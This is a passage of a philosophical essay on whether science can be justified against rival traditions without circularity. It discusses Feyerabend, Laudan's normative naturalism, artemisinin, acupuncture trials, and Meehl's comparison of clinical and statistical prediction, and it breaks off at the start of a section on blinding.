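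Piedrahita objects that Bellarmine used his eyes to read Scripture but believed it because he thought it was the word of God, not because of his eyes. Similarly, someone who reads a letter from a friend needs eyesight to read it, but trusts it because it comes from the friend.

He also argues that the shared standards are too general to decide the dispute. Bellarmine could accept observation for things nearby and doubt it for the heavens. He had looked at the Moon and Venus through a telescope, but nobody can see the Earth move that way. Getting from Galileo's observations to his conclusions required calculations and theories that Bellarmine had no reason of his own to accept.

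Piedrahita's own solution starts from the commitment that we are not radically and systematically mistaken, which the philosopher Duncan Pritchard attributes to everyone who inquires. Piedrahita proposes that people should give up a basic method if it could lead them to think they are mistaken in this way, and if they could adopt another that would not. He thinks this counts against Bellarmine, who could keep his trust in Scripture only by supposing that astronomy, geometry and optics had gone badly wrong. Galileo would at most have to conclude that his religious beliefs were mistaken, and he could carry on with his inquiries.

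This test is promising because people apply it to their own beliefs, so it does not obviously break Feyerabend's rule. But it is less neutral than it looks. Piedrahita assumes that losing one's religious beliefs does not undermine the rest of one's thinking, whereas Bellarmine might have thought that nothing could undermine it more. Brahe's system also gave Bellarmine a way to keep his geometry and optics along with a stationary Earth. The test would work better against someone whose method kept failing in ways he could not explain, but he might already have recognised the problem without a philosopher's help.

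### Bland's attempt to avoid the circle

Bland (2016), in *Circularity, Scepticism and Epistemic Relativism*, accepts that circular defences are no answer to the relativist, because supporters of many different systems can give them. He therefore tries to defend science without one. Piedrahita (2020), in *Epistemic Relativism and Circularity*, sets out his argument, which distinguishes between using a method and justifying another method by it. Applied to Bellarmine, it goes roughly like this:

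1. Nobody can learn anything from Scripture without using observation and ordinary inference.
2. A method is no more reliable than the methods people must use to apply it.
3. Galileo's other methods, such as using a telescope, are justified by observation and ordinary inference, and are at least as reliable as they are.
4. We should prefer the most reliable system available.

*Conclusion.* We should prefer Galileo's system to Bellarmine's.

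Bland hopes that Bellarmine could accept each premise without first trusting Galileo. Piedrahita doubts that Bellarmine would accept the second. Bellarmine could say that reading the Bible while drunk makes his reading less reliable, but not the Bible. Bland allows exceptions to this premise. Scientists need their memories to carry out an experiment, but they can reach results more reliable than memory because they can correct its mistakes. Bellarmine might say that Scripture corrects the mistakes of the senses.

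A tide table provides a counterexample to the premise. Suppose a harbour master has poor eyesight. She can read large print at arm's length but cannot judge the height of the water from the quay. She needs her eyes to read the table, yet it gives her much better forecasts than she could make by looking at the water. Likewise, Bellarmine needed eyes that were good enough for reading, but this is no evidence of how good they were for astronomy.

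The third premise is doubtful too. If an astronomer's calculation has ten independent steps, and she gets each one right 99 percent of the time, she will get all ten right only about 90 percent of the time. Piedrahita adds that even if all the premises were true, they would show only that Galileo's system is at least as reliable as Bellarmine's. Bellarmine would still need a reason to think Galileo's system is more reliable.

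None of this makes relativism true. Carter (2016), in *Incommensurability, Circularity and Epistemic Relativism*, agrees that circularity is a serious problem for anyone who tries to justify basic standards, but argues that it supports relativism no more than it supports some other views. A sceptic will conclude from the same problem that no system is justified, not that all systems are equally valid. Other philosophers will conclude that we may trust our basic standards without an argument.

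The dispute between Galileo and Bellarmine is a good example for relativists partly because nothing practical, such as navigation, depended in 1615 on who was right, and Bellarmine had not promised that Scripture would help anyone predict anything. Because the rainmaker promised rain, he cannot tell the villagers that rain is the wrong thing to look for, although he can still say that only the insincere fail or question how the villagers compare one drought with another.

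## Whether science has been fairly compared with its rivals

Villagers can test a rainmaker by comparing similar dry spells with and without his ceremony. It is harder to test science this way, because few of its rivals are left. Feyerabend thought this was no accident. In the second part of *Science in a Free Society*, he answers people who say that science deserves its special position because of its results. He says their argument works only if two conditions hold:

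1. No other view has ever produced anything comparable.
2. The results of science owe nothing to non-scientific sources.

He thought both were false. They resemble the comparison and attribution premises but are stronger than the argument from usefulness needs. The harbour master can prefer a forecaster who is right on 95 days to an oracle that is right on 55 without saying the oracle has achieved nothing. The forecaster can also deserve credit even if a fisherman gave him the idea of measuring the tides. So we need to ask whether Feyerabend's evidence also counts against the weaker premises.

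### Farming, navigation and conquest

Feyerabend argues against the first condition by pointing to what people achieved in the Stone Age. They learned to keep fires going, domesticated animals, bred new plants, rotated their fields and crossed oceans. He concludes that if we praise science for its achievements, we should praise myth "a hundred times more fervently", because the inventors of myth started culture while scientists only changed it.

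These achievements are real, though some of his evidence is weak. For navigation he relied on the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl, whose crossing of the Atlantic in a papyrus boat showed only that such a voyage was possible. Better evidence comes from the Pacific. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided a canoe about 4,000 kilometres from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments, using the stars and the ocean swells.

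It is less clear that these are achievements of a rival to science. Farmers who saved seed from their best plants were observing results and keeping what worked, which sounds like a simple form of scientific method. Feyerabend expected this reply, and asked why later scientists so often reached different conclusions if Stone Age people had already been using the correct method. But people who use the same method on different evidence often disagree. A better objection to the reply is that if we call every success scientific after the event, no comparison can count against science.

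To avoid this, defenders of science have to say in advance what they are defending. If they mean learning from trial and error, science has hardly any rivals, because diviners and rainmakers do that too. If they mean controlled experiments, instruments and statistics, they have to count early farming as a success for other methods. They can still argue that the newer methods solve problems faster, since farmers took thousands of years to turn wild grasses into productive crops. Someone choosing a method for the next problem has reason to care more about speed than about who made the most important discoveries first.

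Feyerabend also asked how the rivals of science had lost. He allowed that the new science of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries beat older European science in a more or less fair competition. But he said that science never competed in this way with the myths, religions and practices of non-Western societies. He argued that these traditions declined because colonisers suppressed the people who followed them, and that schools and professional bodies then kept them from returning. Science now prevails, he wrote, because "the show has been rigged in its favour". He added that a defeated idea may still be a good one. The followers of Aristotle defeated atomism and the idea that the Earth moves, but both came back.

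This is a good objection to treating the dominance of science as evidence of its quality. If the port had banned oracles a century ago, the log would contain no successful oracles, and the harbour master could learn nothing from their absence. But the objection shows only that a comparison is missing, not that the rivals would have done well in one. To show that they would have, Feyerabend needed a case in which a suppressed tradition got another chance, and he thought he had found one in China.

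### An old remedy for malaria

According to Feyerabend, Chinese reformers impressed by the West pushed herbal medicine and acupuncture out of schools and hospitals in the early twentieth century. Around 1954, the Communist Party ordered them back in. He says this restored free competition, and that people then discovered traditional medicine had better methods of diagnosis and treatment than Western medicine.

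He gave no figures, and it is doubtful that a party order can create free competition. Doctors may be reluctant to report that a treatment has failed when their government is promoting it. In *Do Certain Countries Produce Only Positive Results?* (1998), Vickers and colleagues collected acupuncture trials from around the world and found that every trial from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan favoured acupuncture. Even a good treatment should fail in some trials by chance, so a record with no failures suggests, as with the rainmakers, that some were left out. Institutions can therefore bias the comparison in favour of a tradition as well as against it.

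The best evidence for Feyerabend comes from artemisinin, a malaria drug that hardly anyone outside China had heard of when he was writing. In 1967 the Chinese government began a secret search for new malaria drugs to help North Vietnam, its ally in the Vietnam War. Tu Youyou, who led one of the research teams, describes the work in *The Discovery of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu) and Gifts from Chinese Medicine* (2011). Her team reviewed more than 2,000 traditional preparations and picked out 640 that might work against malaria. They then tested more than 380 extracts, from about 200 herbs, on infected mice.

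An extract of sweet wormwood, or qinghao, did well at first but failed in later experiments. Tu went back to the old texts. In a fourth-century handbook, the physician Ge Hong advised soaking a handful of qinghao in water, wringing out the juice and drinking it. He did not mention boiling, and Tu wondered whether heat had been destroying the active ingredient. She made a new extract at a lower temperature, using ether. In October 1971 a purified version cleared the parasites from every infected animal. Tu and her colleagues took it themselves to check its safety, and in 1972 they gave it to 21 patients, with good results. They later isolated the active ingredient, artemisinin.

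Much larger trials followed. Dondorp and colleagues compared artesunate, a drug made from artemisinin, with quinine, the standard treatment for severe malaria. In their 2005 trial of 1,461 patients in Asia, 15 percent of those on artesunate died, compared with 22 percent of those on quinine. In their 2010 trial of 5,425 African children, the figures were 8.5 percent and 10.9 percent.

This refutes the second condition, since one of the most useful drugs of the last century owes a great deal to a non-scientific source. Ge Hong's handbook helped Tu choose the plant and suggested how to prepare it. But the other herbs she tested came from the same medical tradition, and most led to nothing. She needed the tests on mice to find out which remedies worked. Doctors also needed large trials to learn that artesunate saves more lives than quinine.

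The traditional texts may have been an efficient place to look for malaria drugs. Tu's team found artemisinin among about 200 herbs, while the US Army screened more than 200,000 compounds during the same period and got only a few useful drugs. However, people tell the story of artemisinin because it succeeded. To know how useful traditional texts are as a source of ideas, we would also have to count the searches that found nothing.

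Philosophers distinguish between finding an idea and testing it, which they call the context of discovery and the context of justification. If scientific method consists mainly of ways to test ideas, it can deserve credit for a drug even when the idea for the drug came from elsewhere. The same reply applies to most of the other borrowings Feyerabend lists, such as what doctors learned from herbalists and midwives. His few examples from astronomy and medicine cannot support his general claim that scientists stole every important idea they have.

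Feyerabend would not have accepted this division of labour. He thought Copernicus had borrowed the moving Earth from Philolaus, an ancient follower of Pythagoras, and had then broken the rules for testing it by keeping his theory even though experience seemed to show that the Earth stands still. If scientists always had to drop a theory when it conflicted with experience, this one would have been abandoned early, which is a good reason not to have such a strict rule. But later astronomers accepted the theory because better instruments and better predictions had given them evidence for it, not because Copernicus had been stubborn. Scientists can therefore hold on to an idea for a time and still test it in the end.

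### Needles in the wrong places

The evidence on acupuncture supports Feyerabend more than his critics might expect, but it does not support the theory behind acupuncture. Traditional acupuncturists put needles into particular points on the body to correct the flow of qi, or vital energy. Researchers usually compare acupuncture both with no acupuncture and with a sham version, in which the needles go into the wrong places or do not pierce the skin.

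*Acupuncture for Chronic Pain* (2018), also by Vickers and colleagues, pools the individual records of 20,827 patients from 39 trials. To combine different pain scales, the researchers used a standardised difference:

d = (average pain in the comparison group − average pain with acupuncture) / standard deviation

Acupuncture's effect was about 0.5 standard deviations compared with no acupuncture and about 0.2 compared with sham acupuncture. The standard deviation measures how much patients' scores vary.

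An earlier analysis by the same group, from 2012, illustrated such numbers with a typical patient who starts with a pain score of 60 out of 100. After the trial, her score might be 43 without acupuncture, 35 with the sham version and 30 with the real one. Real acupuncture would therefore lower her score by 13 points compared with no acupuncture, but the sham would lower it by 8.

A German trial by Haake and colleagues (2007) also included conventional treatment. The 1,162 participants had suffered from back pain for eight years on average. Six months later, 47.6 percent of those given acupuncture had improved, compared with 44.2 percent of those given the sham treatment and 27.4 percent of those given a conventional combination of drugs, physiotherapy and exercise. So a traditional treatment beat a scientific one in a direct comparison, as Feyerabend said could happen, but so did the sham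 treatment.

Some of this advantage may have come from expectations. Patients in the conventional group knew they were not getting needles, and after eight years they may have expected little from more drugs and exercise. The small advantage of real over sham acupuncture is also hard to interpret, because acupuncturists always know which they are giving and may encourage some patients more than others. Madsen and colleagues (2009) pooled 13 trials, found a similarly small difference of 0.17, and could not rule out that bias had caused it.

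Patients who only want less pain have some reason to try acupuncture, whatever explains its effect. But if needles in the wrong places work almost as well, these results give little reason to believe in acupuncture points or qi. Acupuncturists themselves promise pain relief, so this comparison does not break Feyerabend's rule against judging the rivals of science by scientific standards.

### What gets the credit

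The attribution premise is that when science does better than a rival, its methods are the reason. Feyerabend replied that there is no scientific method that could explain the success. He argued that scientists have broken every proposed rule of method at some time, and that progress often depended on their doing so. He gave the rise of atomism and of the wave theory of light as examples. He did not think research was arbitrary, because he thought scientists work out their standards as they go along and revise them when they enter a new field, much as they revise their theories and replace their instruments.

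Kidd, who admires Feyerabend, concedes in *Feyerabend, Science and Scientism* that Feyerabend often exaggerated and was sometimes rude. Kidd reads him as attacking the belief that all the sciences succeed by following one fixed set of rules, rather than science itself. The argument from usefulness does not depend on this belief. A rule can be worth following even if it sometimes does harm. Wearing a seat belt is a good rule, although a few people have died because they could not get out of one.

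We still need to know what the successes have in common. In *Epistemological scientism and the scientific meta-method*, Turunen, Hirvonen and Pättiniemi (2023) support a version of the view that the sciences are our best source of knowledge, but they point out that we cannot tell from a record of success alone what caused it. Without knowing the cause, we cannot tell whether to expect the same success from less typical cases, such as string theory, which some physicists admire and others consider close to pseudoscience.

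Turunen and colleagues suggest that scientists give reasons that other people can examine. This fits the example of artemisinin, since anyone with infected mice and sweet wormwood could check Tu's work. It also separates the harmonic forecaster from the priest, because nobody else can examine the oracle's reasons. But historians and philosophers give such reasons too. Turunen and colleagues accept this and count the humanities among the sciences. Their suggestion therefore can't explain why physicists have helped to produce so much more technology than historians.

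Some technology has come before the science that explains it. In the 1790s the French confectioner Nicolas Appert began sealing food in glass bottles and heating them in boiling water, and he published his procedure in 1810. Nobody knew why it worked. The chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac thought the food kept because the bottles contained no oxygen. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur showed that microbes make food spoil and that heat kills them.

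So theory deserves no credit for the first food Appert preserved, though method may deserve some, because he spent years trying different foods and heating times and recording what happened. Theory became useful in the 1890s, when researchers in Boston found that some bacteria survive boiling and worked out how much more heat canners needed to kill them.

### Tracing patents back to research papers

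Appert is only one example, and defenders of science could answer with the transistor or the laser. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, looked for a general pattern in 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. They traced each patent's references to see whether any led to a paper. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science, a patent that cites such a patent is two steps away, and so on.

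Researchers found that 61 percent of patents lead back through citations to at least one paper, and 80 percent of papers that have been cited at least once lead forward to a patent. The chain is usually two to four citations long.

These figures make it hard to believe that technology develops without much help from research. But a reference does not prove that the inventor used the paper. Lawyers and patent examiners add references too, often to show how an invention differs from earlier work. A chain of four references is weaker evidence still, since a long enough chain could link almost any patent to some paper. The figures could also be too low, because inventors learn a great deal of science at school and never cite it.

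In *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions*, Poege and colleagues (2019) found that patents linked to the least cited papers were worth about as much as patents with no direct link to science, while patents linked to the most highly cited papers were worth about twice as much. If the links were only a formality, it should not matter much which papers a patent cites, so this suggests that good research helps inventors. But rich companies can afford both better scientists and better engineers, so wealth might explain part of the pattern.

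To separate the effect of research from the effect of its surroundings, we would ideally give some fields extra money at random and count the patents that follow. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found something close to this at the US National Institutes of Health, where the way applications are ranked gives some areas of research more money than others for reasons unrelated to how promising they are. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, they estimate that an extra $10 million leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies.

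This is much better evidence for the attribution premise than a chain of references, because it shows that research causes some inventions. It does not show which part of research is responsible, and it does not compare science with a rival, since nobody gave herbalists 10 million dollars and measured what they produced. Patents are also a doubtful measure for such a comparison, because companies can patent useless inventions and healers often do not patent useful ones.

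### Counting papers and citations

In *What's so bad about Scientism?* (2017), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compares science with rival academic disciplines. He defends "Weak Scientism", the view that scientific knowledge is the best knowledge we have, though not the only kind. He uses "knowledge" to mean what academics publish.

He says scientists produce more research than scholars in the arts and humanities. In the United States, the arts and humanities produced 1 to 3 percent of research articles between 1996 and 2014. About 82 percent of humanities articles are never cited, compared with 27 percent in the natural sciences and 12 percent in medicine.

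He also says that scientific knowledge is better in quality, because scientific theories explain more, predict more and allow us to do more. His example is the theory of relativity, which explains the orbits of planets, predicted that massive objects bend light, and helps engineers make satellite navigation accurate. He compares it with the philosophical claim that there is an external world, which has no such uses. The comparison is hardly fair, since he chose one of the greatest successes of science and a claim that nobody has ever tried to use as a tool.

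In *Defending Some Objections to Moti Mizrahi's Arguments for Weak Scientism*, the philosopher Christopher Brown (2018) objects that both measures favour science from the start. Counting new articles rewards new discoveries, which scientific methods are designed to produce, and leaves out what people learn from teachers, conversation and old books. Plato and Shakespeare still influence scholars, but they do not appear in a count of citations to recent articles. Philosophers, unsurprisingly, also do badly on a test of technological usefulness. Brown adds that a little knowledge of an important subject may be worth more than a lot of knowledge of a trivial one.

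Wills (2018), in *Weak Scientism*, asks why the quantity of publications should matter at all. If Shakespeare scholars published more than physicists, nobody would conclude that the Shakespeare scholars had better knowledge. He thinks scientists publish more because companies and armies pay for their work.

Mizrahi (2018) accepts the first point in *Why Scientific Knowledge Is Still the Best*. He says that science is superior only as things stand, so the comparison would change if literary scholars overtook physicists on this measure. But this makes the measure look worse, because a university could then improve its knowledge of literature just by asking for shorter and more frequent articles.

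He does not really answer the point about money. In an earlier reply, *In Defense of Weak Scientism*, he even argues that scientific knowledge is harder to produce because it takes more time, people and money. If so, some of the difference in output may be due to money rather than method, and the attribution premise has to rule out that kind of explanation.

Mizrahi has a better defence of his measures of quality. He argues that scholars in every field look for the best explanation of something, and that a good explanation has to be testable whatever it is about. Wills replies that testing means different things in different fields. A scholar tests an interpretation of a James Joyce novel by reading the novel closely, and doesn't need to predict anything new.

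Both are partly right. An interpretation of a novel can fail, for instance if a later chapter contradicts it, so scholars do test their explanations. But this does not mean we should rank their work by how well it predicts new events. The yardstick premise is reasonable when people want predictions or technology, but they read Joyce for other reasons.

In a 2025 statement, *For and Against Scientism*, Mizrahi says that critics have misunderstood the argument from success. They object that the success of science does not prove that science is the only source of knowledge. He answers that the argument treats success as strong evidence, not proof, and only for the weaker claim that science is the best source.

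This is a sensible way to state the argument, and it avoids one of Feyerabend's conditions, because science can be the best source even if other sources have produced something comparable. But showing that science is better than its rivals still requires comparing it with them, and Mizrahi's figures cover only academic subjects, not herbalists, navigators or the Hopi.

Wills teaches many students descended from the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of eastern Canada. They do not like to hear that their elders have an inferior kind of knowledge, and he says that governments have used such claims to justify taking Indigenous people's land and children. Mizrahi replies to such objections that a belief's harmful effects are not evidence that it is false. That is correct, but citation counts do not show how good the elders' knowledge is. If an elder and a visiting scientist disagree about when the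 ice on a local lake will be safe to cross, we would have to compare their past forecasts for that lake.

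## Testing single rules of method by their record

People could choose between the elder and the scientist by comparing two ways of forecasting the ice on one lake, without deciding whether science as a whole is better than the traditions of the Mi'kmaq. Larry Laudan, who criticised Peirce's idea that induction corrects itself, thought philosophers should likewise judge scientific method by testing one rule at a time. He called this view normative naturalism. It is naturalist because it treats rules of method as claims about the world that can be investigated like any others, and normative because the results are supposed to show what scientists ought to do.

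### Rules as advice about reaching a goal

In 1987 Laudan proposed that every rule of method links a means to a goal, in the form "anyone who wants y should do x." People often leave the goal out, as when a doctor tells a patient to stop smoking without mentioning health, but her advice is good only if stopping tends to improve health. Sankey (2020) explains in *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* that this makes evidence relevant to method, because the history of science may show whether doing x has led to y.

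Laudan had earlier relied on intuition to test theories of method. In 1977 he suggested listing historical episodes that scientifically educated people find clearly rational or irrational, and rejecting any theory that did not fit the list. By 1986 he had given this up, because people disagree about such episodes and several theories of method might fit all of them. A theory that rests only on our intuitions also gives us no grounds for criticising them. He also came to think that whether past scientists were rational is a separate question from whether their methods worked. For example, an astronomer who wanted better horoscopes may have chosen sensible means, given his beliefs, without leaving us a rule worth following.

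Laudan's best-known example is Popper's advice to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are claims that people add to a theory only to save it from a failed prediction. The priest's explanation that the crew had offended the sea is one. Laudan rewrote the advice to include a goal: if you want to develop very risky theories, meaning ones that could easily turn out to be wrong, avoid ad hoc hypotheses.

In this form the rule is hard to dispute, since an excuse that protects a theory makes it less risky almost by definition. The rule may be false if the goal is different. According to Nola and Sankey (2000), in *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend*, Laudan thought the historical record counted against the rule "if you want theories that predict reliably, reject ad hoc hypotheses". Nola and Sankey also describe a case in which an excuse was correct. If the Earth moves round the sun, the stars should seem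 to shift slightly during the year, but nobody in Copernicus's time could see this. Copernicus said the stars were too far away, and he was right, though astronomers took three hundred years to confirm it by observation.

One such case does not refute the rule, because the claim behind it is about what usually happens. We can write it as

P(y | x) > P(y | x′)

This means that people who do x reach the goal y more often than people who do any of the available alternatives. To test the rule, we need to know how often people succeeded without following it, just as the villagers needed to know how often it rained without a ceremony.

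The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* points out that hardly any philosopher would deny that history is evidence for rules of this kind. Laudan's controversial claim is that all rules of method are of this kind.

### A rule for testing rules

Laudan needed at least one starting rule to learn anything from these records. In short, the rule is that if one kind of action has consistently promoted a goal and a rival kind has failed to, we should assume that the first is more likely to promote it in future. Sankey (1996) quotes the rule in full in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*.

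This applies the projection premise to one rule at a time, so it is inductive. The priest can question it as he questioned the harbour master's use of her log.

Laudan gave two reasons for accepting the starting rule. Philosophers of science who disagree about nearly everything else seem to assume it, so they can use it as neutral ground. He also thought it was a sound way of learning from experience, and wrote that if it is not sound, "no general rule is". The first reason is more useful for settling arguments than as evidence for the rule, because everyone might be wrong. Sankey accepts this, and says that agreement on the rule lets philosophers debate the evidence for other rules. The second reason resembles the defence of induction as the only method that could work, which needs an argument of its own.

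The starting rule covers only the easy case in which one method has consistently worked and its rival has failed, but most methods have mixed records. Laudan sometimes spoke of relative frequencies instead, which required statistics to decide how many historical cases to examine and how to choose them. Nola and Sankey add that the published tests of his programme did not count large numbers of episodes. Researchers mostly checked a proposed rule against a few historical cases, a different method with its own problems.

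Laudan proposed to make up for this shortage of tools gradually, by using each rule that passes its test to test others. For example, if random samples have proved more accurate than hand-picked ones, historians can use random sampling to choose which episodes to study.

Guillaumin (2008) argues that Laudan cannot satisfactorily explain two common situations: scientists face a methodological problem that nobody has faced before, or a successful rule stops working. Opinion pollsters, for instance, used to get good samples by calling landlines at random, until many households gave up their landlines. A defender of Laudan could say that the rule had always depended on nearly everyone owning a landline, and that pollsters could learn this from experience. But pollsters could not have predicted the failure from the record of past polls alone, and scientists who face an entirely new problem have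 no record to consult.

### Worrall and the need for something fixed

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan argued that scientific theories, methods and aims all change, and that scientists can use any of them to criticise the others. The philosopher John Worrall thought this led to relativism. He argued that if no principles for judging theories stay the same, we can say that science has progressed according to the standards we happen to accept now, but people with other standards could say the opposite with equal right.

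Laudan answered that keeping the same standards would not help. Even if scientists had always used the same methods, a relativist could still ask what justified them, and their long use would not be an answer. We need to know whether some methods are better than others. If present methods reach a goal more reliably than earlier ones did, we have a reason to use them, and we can say that scientists made progress by adopting them.

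Worrall replied that nobody can justify methods in the way Laudan demanded. We support a rule with evidence, but someone can ask why we accept that evidence, and then why we accept our answer. In the end, he wrote, one can only "dig in one's heels" and assert some basic principles of rationality without argument.

Laudan seems right that rules of method need not stay constant. Doctors in 1750 did not run blinded trials, and their doing so now is no more suspicious than their use of better microscopes. But Worrall is right that something has to stay in place while everything else is tested, and in Laudan's system this is the starting rule. Laudan said he saw no reason to treat any rule as immune from revision. Suppose the starting rule began to fail, so that methods with good records regularly did badly afterwards. To conclude that we should stop using the rule, we would have to expect these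 failures to continue, and we would be relying on the same rule to form that expectation.

Sankey thinks Laudan can refuse the demand for a deeper justification, because scientists do not ask for one and sceptics who do are misusing the word "justification". This reply is reasonable for two doctors who disagree about how to run a trial, but it will not satisfy someone who, like Feyerabend, wants to know why scientists' standards should decide the matter.

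### Standards that may not be means to anything

In chess, "castle early" is advice about how to win, which a player could test on a database of games, whereas "bishops move diagonally" is part of what makes the game chess. Doppelt (1990) argues in *The Naturalist Conception of Methodological Standards in Science* that some rules of method are more like the rule about bishops. They define what a scientific community counts as evidence, proof or explanation, and scientists defend or attack them by asking how well the rules fit with their other scientific judgements.

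Laudan accepted that the study of method, like physics, involves conceptual analysis as well as observation. This answers some of Doppelt's examples but weakens the original claim. If a community counts only controlled experiments as proof that a drug works, we can test whether drugs that pass such experiments go on to help patients, but we cannot test the decision to call this "proof" in the same way. Doppelt's point matters more for a general theory of scientific rationality than for the argument from usefulness, which is about whether methods produce results.

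Siegel raised a deeper problem, and *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* reconstructs and criticises his argument. Suppose someone tells a smoker who wants to be healthier to stop smoking. In the paper's reconstruction, Siegel begins from the idea that it would be irrational for the smoker to follow this advice without good reason to believe it would work. If having good reason also meant following a rule as a means to some goal, the smoker would need good reason to believe that this rule works too, and so on without end. Siegel concluded that evidence must be able to support a belief whatever anyone's goals are.

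*Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* answers with an example from blackjack. A player holding 11 doubles his bet while the dealer shows a six, which is the right move for someone who wants to win. The bet is good by that standard even if he has never heard of the rule or is trying to lose. Likewise, a belief can meet a standard of good evidence even if the believer has no opinion about the standard. The smoker therefore doesn't need an endless series of further beliefs.

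This stops the regress, but Siegel is still right that the strength of evidence does not depend on what a person cares about. If records show that smoking causes cancer, a smoker cannot weaken the evidence by deciding that he does not care about cancer, or even about truth. Laudan could say that his starting rule also has an unstated goal, and Nola and Sankey suggest that this goal is truth. That would be awkward for Laudan, who thought truth was not a sensible goal for scientific theories. But his doubts were about theories whose truth nobody can check, and the harbour master can check whether a forecast came true.

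### Whether any goal will do

If rules are only means to goals, a bad goal can justify a bad rule. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, imagines a creationist who says science should look for theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. An accurate translation of the Torah would then be an excellent research tool, and scientists would have to reject most of geology.

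Laudan therefore proposed three constraints on scientific goals.

- People must be able to achieve them and to tell when they have done so. Laudan rejected certainty about universal laws because it is unattainable, and "elegance" because its admirers cannot define it. He rejected truth because we have no way of telling when a theory has reached it.
- The goals must be consistent with each other.
- They must fit the tradition, which means that they must still count most of the best existing scientific work as good science.

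Cíntora objects that the first constraint rules out ideals we can approach but never reach. A tide forecaster who aims to make no errors will never succeed, but she may make fewer every year, and it would be odd to call her irrational. Laudan could require only that we can approach a goal, but then he would have less reason to exclude truth as a goal.

The creationist's goal could satisfy the first two constraints, so the third has to exclude it. Cíntora asks who decides which past work was exemplary. Laudan's answer relies on practical standards of success such as prediction and control. This is the yardstick premise, which the creationist has already rejected.

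Siegel objected that observation may show that a goal is impossible, but not that we ought to give it up. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, replies that a naturalist can find this norm in scientific practice, by observing that scientists criticise each other for pursuing impossible goals. But scientists may not always have done this, and they might stop. Freedman accepts that naturalists are therefore committed to a kind of relativism, but denies that this prevents them from criticising irrational science.

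So Laudan has no argument that would force a creationist to care about prediction. But many disputes about method are between people who already share a practical goal, and they can ignore this difficulty. For example, a psychiatrist and a statistician may both want to know which patients will recover.

### Equations against experts

One dispute of this kind has produced almost a century of evidence. Doctors, psychologists and parole boards often predict how someone will do by studying the case and forming an overall judgement, but they could instead put a few facts into a fixed formula. In Laudan's form, the rule being tested is "if you want accurate predictions about people, combine the facts with a formula rather than in your head".

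The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his account of a study in which Theodore Sarbin compared predictions of first-term grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's rank at school and aptitude test score into an equation worked out from an earlier group. Experienced counsellors had the same two numbers, along with further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, while the counsellors' had correlations of 0.35 and 0.69. These differences were not statistically significant, but the extra information had not made the counsellors' predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

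A larger study by R. S. Melton compared a similar equation with 14 counsellors who interviewed 543 new students for about an hour each. On average, the equation's predictions were closer to the students' actual grades. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. When counsellors saw the equation's prediction and adjusted it, they tended to make it less accurate.

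Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He predicted success or failure by counting how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the length of sentence, were in a prisoner's favour. His predictions of success were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for two prison psychiatrists. His predictions of failure were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had been allowed to set aside an unknown number of prisoners as doubtful.

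Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies concerned success in education, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness, and he knew little about how skilled some of the experts were. A few researchers had also tested their equations on the same people they had used to fit them, which gave the equations an unfair advantage.

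A later and much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate than experts. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. Another review, of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found an advantage for formulas of about 13 percent in its most carefully selected sample.

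### Why the answer key matters

We can compare two methods of prediction fairly if we have an independent answer key, which is a way to find out which predictions were right without relying on either method. Sarbin had one because the university awarded the grades without consulting his clerk or his counsellors. Even a counsellor who thinks equations are worthless can look up the grades and count his own mistakes.

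In some studies, the outcomes used to check the predictions were less reliable. Someone has to judge whether a psychiatric patient has recovered, and that person may share the clinician's training or know what the clinician predicted. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes an early study in which the outcome ratings were probably contaminated in the clinicians' favour.

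Even when the correct answers are known, people have to decide how to score the predictions. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's comparisons involve few possible outcomes and machine-readable facts, and that researchers score the predictions only on average. Under these conditions, decision theory itself favours statistical rules.

Suppose 70 percent of students with a certain school record pass their first year. A clerk who predicts that all of them will pass is right 70 percent of the time. A counsellor who also expects 70 percent to pass, but chooses which ones by irrelevant impressions, is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). He can beat the clerk only if his impressions contain information that the clerk's rule leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a professor who nearly always goes to the cinema on a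 certain night but has just broken his leg. A formula based on the professor's habit would predict that he will go, but anyone who knows about the leg should ignore it.

Recht's point means that the studies give little help with questions that have no short list of answers, such as why a student is unhappy. It does not make the studies unfair to experts, since counsellors also want to be right about most of their students.

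The evidence also led to a more precise rule. In one study that Meehl discussed, skilled readers of case files rated several features of each case and also made an overall prediction. The overall predictions were useless, but a crude formula that combined the same readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the outcomes of 47 new cases. This suggests that experts can observe the features of a case well even when they combine them poorly. An employer or a clinic could therefore keep the experts and use a formula to combine their observations.

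### Testing blinded trials without a key

Medical researchers have a rule, called blinding, that is harder to test. Under this rule, the people who judge whether patients have improved should not know who received the treatment, because an assessor who expects a treatment to work may see improvement that is not there.

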